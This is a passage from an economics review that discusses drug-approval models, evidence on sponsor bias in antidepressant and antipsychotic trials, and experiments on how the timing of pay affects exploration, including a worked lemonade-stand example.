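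If an agent could stop after any patient and applied for approval as soon as he reached the standard, his evidence would always only just meet it. Results would then pile up at the standard, which they do not. Conventional trials fix their size in advance, so companies mostly decide between trials whether to continue, after a large amount of evidence has arrived at once. Models with a few large trials are therefore closer to current practice than those in which the agent can stop after any patient.

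#### The same drugs with different sponsors

Companies can conceal results more easily in medical journals. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine sponsored by its manufacturer, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on a placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other paroxetine trials, the rates were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points.

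Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the alternatives was about 49% larger than average when its own manufacturer was involved. Oostrom compares the same pairs of drugs across trials, so companies testing better drugs or choosing weaker rivals can't explain this. The result hardly changes after accounting for the dose, the length of the trial and the kinds of patients enrolled, which companies might choose to favour their own products. It could still reflect differences that nobody recorded, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

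Unpublished trials seem to matter much more. Oostrom found 77 of them, and companies were less likely to publish when their own drug had done badly. To estimate the full effect, Oostrom assumes that companies and other sponsors ran four trials for every one in the data, and that the missing trials resemble the 77. Under these assumptions, the advantage of sponsorship shrinks by about 90%. If only the unpublished trials are counted as four each, it shrinks by about half. The figure of four is based on the registry, because the data include results for only 23% of the relevant trials that sponsors had registered.

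This is good evidence that agents hide bad results when they can, but it doesn't show that they mislead the regulator. The FDA receives trial reports directly from the companies. It had already approved 86% of the drugs in the data when the trial came out, so the main audience was doctors.

The advantage of sponsorship shrank after 2005, when leading journals began to refuse trials that sponsors hadn't registered in advance. Readers can see from a registry how many trials there were, so they can assume, like the principal in the earlier models, that missing results are bad. But attitudes to publication were changing in the same years, and a 2007 law required companies to report results, so Oostrom can't isolate the effect of registration.

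### Are slow approvals worse?

McClellan's falling approval standard implies that approvals that follow long testing are more likely to be mistaken. Carpenter and Ting also study mistaken approvals, but they examine how these vary with company size, separately for drugs with long and short development times.

In the model, the company knows whether its product is strong or weak, and everyone sees the test results. A strong product deserves approval after one success, while a weak one needs two. The regulator can't tell them apart, so she refuses some applications to discourage companies with weak products from applying too soon.

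After an early success, the maker of a weak product can apply immediately or test again. Cheap tests make testing again more attractive, so the regulator doesn't have to refuse as many early applications, and more weak products get through. After an early failure, a company that pays for another expensive test shows confidence in its product. This makes the regulator more willing to approve, which also lets more weak products through. Carpenter and Ting assume that large companies can test more cheaply, so bad approvals should increase with company size when development is short and decrease with it when development is long.

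Carpenter and Ting look for mistaken approvals in two sets of drugs. The first is 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985 and reviewed by government auditors, half of which later needed serious changes to their labels. The second is 1,071 drugs approved from 1984 onwards, 6.1% of which had left the market in at least one other highly developed country. They measure a company's size by the number of experimental drugs it had previously developed.

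The evidence for drugs with short development times is weak. Among larger companies, label changes increase with company size in a group of 18 drugs developed in under six years, but the pattern disappears when the cutoff is eight years. The evidence for drugs with long development times is more consistent, and both label changes and foreign withdrawals decrease with company size.

The effect on withdrawals may simply reflect how long each drug has been on the market. The analysis compares earlier and later drugs from the same company, and the later drugs have both a higher count of previous drugs and less time in which to be withdrawn. The analysis that finds a significant effect on withdrawals does not adjust for the year. The analysis of label changes does, so it is the better evidence.

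Carpenter and Ting also find some signs of fewer mistakes when the FDA was speeding up its reviews, after a 1992 law let it charge companies fees and hire more staff. The law shortened the wait after testing had finished, while McClellan's prediction is about how long the company spends testing, so this finding doesn't test his prediction. Carpenter and Ting add that better methods of detecting hazards could have reduced mistakes over the same period.

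Waiting times also depend on the applicant. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* examines 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. It attributes most of the large companies' faster approvals to the FDA's greater familiarity with them and its preference for the first drugs to enter a disease market. Anyone testing McClellan's prediction would have to measure the time spent on trials separately from the time spent waiting for the FDA's decision.

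#### The same pattern without an agent

Even a clear link between long testing and bad approvals might have nothing to do with keeping a company from quitting. *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, an earlier report on the experiments in Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2025), *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups*, describes people who collected costly information before making a decision. When they could collect it step by step, their later decisions were less accurate than their early ones, whereas Wald's rule would have kept accuracy constant with a constant price per sample. These people had no agent to keep from quitting, and their accuracy may have fallen because they grew tired of waiting.

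Trial records could in principle distinguish between the two explanations. McClellan's regulator lowers her standard only when the evidence reaches a new low. A drug whose results stay mediocre without getting worse should therefore face the same standard in the fifth year as in the first. An impatient regulator would lower the standard even for that drug.

The experiments also compare sequential collection with the older method of choosing the amount of information in advance. Participants who had to choose in advance collected too much. Groups behave differently from individuals, deciding faster and less accurately under majority rule, and Reshidi and colleagues find that groups collecting information step by step do better under unanimity. The approval models treat the regulator as one person, but FDA review teams use voting rules, as Carpenter and Ting mention. A team's voting rule could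 therefore change its effective approval standard even if the written standard stayed the same.

### Changing how people are paid

The timing of pay is easier to test, because an experimenter can assign contracts at random. In Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), people ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could fine-tune the strategy they had inherited or move to a new location and try a very different one. One group received a fixed wage. A second received half of the profits, according to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*. The third group's contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. This group explored more and was more likely to discover a new strategy.

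A made-up example shows why timing matters. Suppose the inherited strategy earns 100 per round. Exploring earns 50 per round for the first ten rounds, but has a 40% chance of finding a strategy that earns 200 per round for the last ten. If it finds none, the player goes back to earning 100 per round.

| | Keep the old strategy | Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total profit | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Player's pay from half of all profits | 1,000 | 950 |
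| Player's pay from half of the profits in the last ten rounds | 500 | 700 |

A player paid for all 20 rounds keeps the old strategy, while one paid only for the last ten explores. Exploring lowers the expected profit in this case, so the principal would prefer that the player didn't explore. A contract that produces more exploration is therefore not always better, and comparing three contracts can't show which of all possible contracts is best.

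The experiment supports the general claim that people explore more when early failure costs them less. It can't show how the reward for success should change over time. In the financing models, that depends on whether the agent has money he could pocket, and the lemonade sellers had none.

The same difference matters for severance pay. Ederer and Manso found that the threat of dismissal discouraged exploration and that severance pay reduced this effect. Paying for failure is much safer here than in Bergemann and Hege's model, where the entrepreneur can divert the funds.

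Neither laboratory study pairs a player who pays for samples and gains from approval with another who decides whether to approve. Researchers could build such an experiment from the running example, giving some players a fixed standard of five net successes and others McClellan's falling standard. The falling standard should make players quit at three net failures instead of two. This would raise the share of products approved only from 27% to 32%, so detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,200 plays under each rule. Recording the score at which each player quits would test the prediction more directly.
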